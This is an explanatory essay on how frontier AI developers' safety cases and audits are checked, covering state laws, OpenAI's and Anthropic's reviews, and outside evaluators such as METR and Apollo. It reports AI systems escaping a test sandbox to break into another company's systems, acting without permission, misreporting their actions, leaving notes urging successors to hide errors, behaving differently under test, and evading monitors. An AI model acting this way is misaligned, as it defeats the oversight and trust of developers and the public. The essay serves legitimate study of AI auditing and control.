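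SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit, and it lets developers choose their own thresholds and methods. A developer with a vague framework may therefore find it easier to comply than one that has made precise promises. The public can compare both frameworks, but outsiders usually can't see the test results behind a summary.

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

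Illinois' SB 315 goes further and requires annual independent audits from 2028. How much these audits reveal depends on their criteria. If an auditor compares a developer's conduct with the developer's own framework, a clean report shows only that the developer followed it. Judging whether the framework is adequate requires an outside standard or an auditor with the authority to criticise it. British defence contracts divide the work in the same way between the contractor's auditor and the ministry's.

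Two California bills from 2025 concerned AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let private organisations approved by the attorney general certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries. That protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, and perhaps to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency so that the public could identify them.

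On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). On paper, the accord goes further than SB 53, which doesn't require an external auditor. But California can take a developer to court for breaking its own published framework, while the accord depends on the companies' willingness to keep to it.

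## How are frontier AI developers' safety cases and audit reports checked?

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI models write safety cases, as nuclear and aviation companies do. After review, the case would go to whoever makes major decisions such as whether to release the model, for example the company's board or a regulator. They would treat the model as unsafe until they found the argument convincing.

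Some developers have published safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies on which capabilities call for extra safeguards. In a safety case, a developer must do more than show that it followed its framework. If the framework requires no safeguards below a certain level of capability, the developer must explain why a model just below that level is safe enough to release.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a hypothetical model that anyone with a free account can use. The case is meant to show that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Nobody could test this directly, because supporting so low a rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The sketch therefore relies on an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause serious harm even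 if it tried. Experts set a limit for each dangerous capability, and tests show that the model stays below it. The developer adds a margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and must write a new case once improvements exceed that margin. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be sufficient.

Inability arguments stop working as models improve. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that, OpenAI could hardly argue that its best models are incapable of a serious cyberattack. For more dangerous models, Buhl and colleagues suggest arguing either that safeguards work or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm. The second claim is especially hard to test, because a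 model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

### Have AI developers borrowed enough?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises this work from the standpoint of established safety engineering. The main reason to use safety cases in AI is that they have worked in other safety-critical industries, but this reason no longer holds if AI researchers adopt the name without the methods.

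Feakins and colleagues' most important criticism is that AI researchers mostly focus on the moment of release, arguing that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not merely because test planes did not crash. For an AI model, such decisions include what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

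They also find mistakes in the arguments themselves. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two. Another proposal would turn successful safety cases into fixed rules, although regulators adopted safety cases to get away from such rules. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case only confirms a decision already made.

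The comparison with engines is of limited help to a developer. An engineer can explain why a turbine blade survives a bird strike, but nobody designs a language model's behaviour part by part, so the safety argument has to rely more on tests of the finished model. Developers still make choices during training, however, and a reviewer who sees only the final tests can't question them. Buhl and colleagues used release decisions as their main example, but said that safety cases could inform development decisions too.

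### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 partly address the complaint about timing, because they apply to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not later use of a model inside or outside the company.

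The guidelines list practices, and a reviewer has to work out which claim each one supports. The left-hand column below is one attempt to do this.

| Claim that needs support | What the guidelines recommend |
|---|---|
| Training does not reward cheating. | Manual review and quality checks of training data, and lower scores for models that exploit their test environment |
| The model does not behave well only because it recognises tests. | Measurements of how often it recognises a test, with levels that block further progress |
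| The model cannot escape from its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs. | Repeated attacks on the sandbox by versions of the model from the training run |
| Staff would notice misbehaviour in time. | Live monitoring, with an alert that reaches a person on call and can pause the run automatically |
| Nobody has altered the record. | Transcripts of the agents' actions in storage that allows no later changes |

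The last row matters for every later check because a reviewer can't investigate an incident if somebody has edited the logs. The guidelines also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the programs that grade it. Otherwise the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well, and monitoring that reasoning would no longer provide useful evidence.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research, internal use and public release. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, and "overseen" by the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This wording gives neither body a veto, but the committee can halt a model's release, as Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025. That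 power does not cover internal exercises, such as the one during which the Hugging Face incident happened.

In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI's staff act on bad test results, but weaker evidence about safety cases, because a developer could cancel a release over two bad scores without writing any argument.

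Decisions about training are harder for outsiders to follow. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, two days after it published the guidelines. It announced the resumption three weeks later, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The claim that OpenAI has "introduced safety cases" therefore does not imply that an independent assessor has accepted a complete argument.

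### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are its nearest equivalent to safety cases. Anthropic asked an internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to write reviews of the first report, a pilot published in October 2025. A later one, the Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, concludes that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions is "very low but not negligible".

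Intelligibberish's *METR Finds Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's AI Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that outside reviewers agreed with this conclusion but would have been less confident without data from the model's public use, which showed no major incidents. Anthropic can't have such data when it decides whether to release a new model, so at that point the reviewers would have only the part of the argument that they found less convincing.

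A METR researcher also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and found some. 4o4-ai, a site that summarises METR's post, reports that Anthropic has since fixed some of them and that METR thought none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims of the Sabotage Risk Report. A top claim may still hold despite a defeater that affects one safeguard, if other branches support the claim independently. But readers can't check METR's judgement, because only Anthropic received the full 26-page report, and only some METR staff received a copy, with passages removed.

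### Seven questions for an audit report

In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The researchers found several weaknesses and described them to OpenAI in a 61-page report. The public received only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The table lists seven questions that a reader can ask about any audit and applies them to this pilot.

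| Question | Why it matters | The METR and Redwood pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Which claim did the auditors examine? | A finding about one safeguard is not a verdict on the model. | Whether OpenAI's internal monitoring has gaps |
| Which system, and on what date? | The developer may have changed it since. | The monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, which OpenAI was already expanding |
| What access did they have? | Auditors can't assess what they never saw. | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, on OpenAI's devices and with an escort on site |
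| What method did they use? | A search that is bound to find nothing proves nothing. | Two people looked for weaknesses for three weeks. |
| Who paid? | Auditors may want to keep a customer. | Press accounts do not mention payment. |
| Who could redact the report? | The missing passages may change its meaning. | OpenAI, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed |
| Did anyone check the fixes? | A developer can believe it has fixed a problem and be wrong. | No. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. |

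Most of these limits don't undermine the pilot's main finding. The two researchers found a weakness in three weeks, which shows that it exists even if they saw little else. If they had found nothing, the short visit and the escort would have been good reasons to doubt the result. Readers still can't estimate how many weaknesses remain. If the researchers had searched separately and reported how many weaknesses they both found, the overlap would have given a rough estimate, as it did for the two people who read Greenwell's safety cases.

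The evaluators examined the system before the fixes, so their work doesn't support any claim about the fixed system. The infusion pump's fault-injection test had the same problem. Readers have only OpenAI's statement about the system after the fixes. OpenAI could let the same evaluators return for a few days to repeat the attacks that had worked.

Good auditors state what they did and did not check. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had estimated the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose files anyone can download and modify. METR stated that it had reviewed only the method, for two of OpenAI's three risk categories, and had not judged whether OpenAI should release the model. Readers who saw only a headline such as "METR reviews gpt-oss" could assume that the review was much broader.

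The exact wording of a conclusion matters too. Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive their developers. Its *Scheming research* reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. This does not establish that the risk is low, because if the earlier models were dangerous, an equally dangerous new one would get the same result. The conclusion is also worded as limited assurance, meaning that no evidence of a problem was found, so its value depends on how hard Apollo looked.

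Auditors' methods deserve more attention because auditors now depend on AI too. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators disclosed this in their report, which lets readers discount findings that no person checked.

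### The agreements of November 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length and shows how much they differ.

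| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six researchers for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI agrees the models, periods and questions, and may ask for redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from during training, samples of its behaviour and monitoring records | One training run. A second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
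| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, test results and safety-case documents, for six weeks | It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers work at OpenAI with Goodfire's own analysis tools | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR has the most freedom over method. Within the chosen training run, it sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, so OpenAI can't steer it towards easy questions about that run. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this arrangement is more limited than METR's October proposal, which asked for a broad survey of misalignment and, ideally, the code access that an employee studying the same questions would have.

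Goodfire's work is more like engineering help than an audit. Its researchers will find and correct unwanted behaviour during training. OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to a press report cited by thezvi. The work may make models safer, but a favourable report from Goodfire about models it helped to train deserves little weight.

Critics object most to the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview. Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive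 conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Employees often know what an auditor should have asked, as the Nimrod's crews did, but an employee with bad news may not want the company to know about the meeting beforehand.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made the same criticism more strongly, arguing that these terms make it easy to hide things. OpenAI had accused them of sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. They have a grievance, but also first-hand knowledge of how the company deals with auditors. thezvi adds that none of the four initial assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A follow-on assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would come closer by examining how test results influence decisions to release a model.

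OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Developers also reasonably worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. That worry helps explain supervised devices and some redactions, but it is a weaker explanation for why assessors can't talk privately to willing engineers.

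### Apollo's four claims as an assurance case

Apollo will assess four claims and publish two reports, one about the first claim and one about the other three. Arranged as an assurance case, with a top claim that paraphrases Apollo's question, they look like this:

| Label | Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | A model in the assessment could not covertly work against OpenAI's intentions without being detected. | P1 to P4 |
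| P1 | Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control. | Training code and data, and records of what the model did and what it earned for it |
| P2 | Strong tests do not provoke subversion. | OpenAI's test results and Apollo's own experiments |
| P3 | Models have not attempted subversion during internal use. | Monitoring records and behaviour that the monitors flagged |
| P4 | The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. | Tests of whether monitors recognise such reasoning |

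Claims P2 and P3 depend on P4. If a model can subvert control without leaving a trace in its reasoning, a reviewer would see clean tests and clean logs whether or not it had done so. This weakness is easy to miss in a diagram that shows the four claims side by side, so it makes sense for a reader of the second report to start with the findings on detectability.

Even if all four are true, P0 does not follow. P4 says that the reasoning would be detectable, but somebody also has to run the monitors on every use of the model and act on the alerts. P3 concerns the past, while P0 is about what a model could do. The argument therefore needs at least two side-claims:

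- OpenAI monitors all relevant use and responds in time.
- Future use will not give the model opportunities or incentives that were absent during the assessment.

Two defeaters are known. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models can behave differently when they know they are being tested. This undercuts the inference from clean test results to P2. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors from users. If that model is in the assessment, the notes are evidence against P1, and Apollo would have to find out whether training had rewarded them.

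As an auditor, Apollo can also report that a claim is false, or that it couldn't assess it.

### What redaction and attestation hide

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. A reader of a redacted report can still check whether P0 follows from P1 to P4, because the claims remain. But readers may be unable to check whether the evidence is good, and must then rely on Apollo's judgement.

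Under a second rule, Apollo can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in August. If OpenAI declines to attest to this, Apollo can look for the gap in the logs, provided August is within the agreed period. If it finds nothing, it can report only that OpenAI declined an attestation and how this limits its conclusions. Readers then know that information is missing, but not how serious it is.

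The rule is sensible because an engineer may be mistaken and Apollo shouldn't report rumours as facts. But it gives OpenAI a say over testimony, whereas OpenAI has no say over Apollo's own experiments. Readers should therefore check how many attestations were declined and which claims they concern. If three declined attestations all concerned P3, that would be a reason to doubt P3, even if the published evidence for it looked good.

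These terms are better for readers than those of the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. METR set a higher standard in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report stated at the start that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR learn more from that statement than from seeing which passages were blacked out.

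### AI Assurance Levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and his co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels to help readers compare audits that differ widely in access and length. At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time with limited access, much as outside evaluators already do. At levels 2 and 3, they get progressively more access and rely less on the developer's word. At level 4, they verify the developer's claims continuously and in a way that would withstand an attempt to deceive them, so that even rival governments could rely on the result in a treaty.

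An audit's level measures how hard it would be to fool the auditor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a developer is hiding a serious problem. If a level 1 audit would expose the problem 10% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance of a hidden problem only to about 18%. If a level 4 audit would expose it 90% of the time, a clean report lowers that chance to about 2%, though the two reports might use exactly the same words.

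By this description, the METR and Redwood pilot belongs near the bottom of the scale because it was short and covered one system, although its access to internal code was unusually deep. Apollo's four months of work would rank higher on time but not clearly on independence, since OpenAI agrees to the questions and selects the staff. A single number can't show such differences, so a reader would still need the seven questions. A high level also doesn't mean that the model is safe, because a very thorough audit may show that it is dangerous. Nobody can yet perform a level 4 audit of a frontier developer, and Brundage and his co-authors call for research to make the highest levels technically possible.

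### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Some people want governments to license private verifiers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the general case in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum level of risk, and each developer would have to hire a licensed verifier to check that it meets them. Competition would give verifiers a reason to invent better tests, and they could pay scarce experts' salaries, which a government agency often can't. A verifier that did poor work would lose its licence. California's SB 813 would have created certifiers of roughly this kind.

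Keller Scholl, responding to proposals for licensed verifiers, argues that auditors paid by developers will compete on speed and cost, because a developer wants its certificate before the planned release date. A verifier that takes three months and finds ten problems is worth more to the public than one that takes three weeks and finds two, but the developer has good reason to hire the second. The thorough verifier then has to work faster or lose customers.

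The threat of losing a licence can prevent this only if the government can recognise poor verification, and disasters are too rare to reveal it. If a careless verifier approves ten models a year and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, there is about a 60% chance that none will occur in five years. In that case, the verifier's record would look the same as a careful competitor's. The licensing authority would have to repeat some of the audits or give verifiers models with known flaws, which would require the same scarce experts that licensing was supposed to make unnecessary.

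Experimental evidence from pollution auditing supports Scholl's view that the customer's power distorts audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment also shows that private auditors can do honest work if someone other than the audited company selects, pays and checks them. It doesn't show which of these changes mattered most, and a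 measurement of smoke is easier to repeat than an assessment of whether a model is deceiving its developer.

That remedy needs a pool of qualified auditors, and few organisations can yet do this work. Removing the fee would not be enough either. METR has a general policy of taking no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission for access. An auditor who hopes for wider access later has some reason to be lenient now, and only a right of access that the developer can't withdraw would remove that reason.
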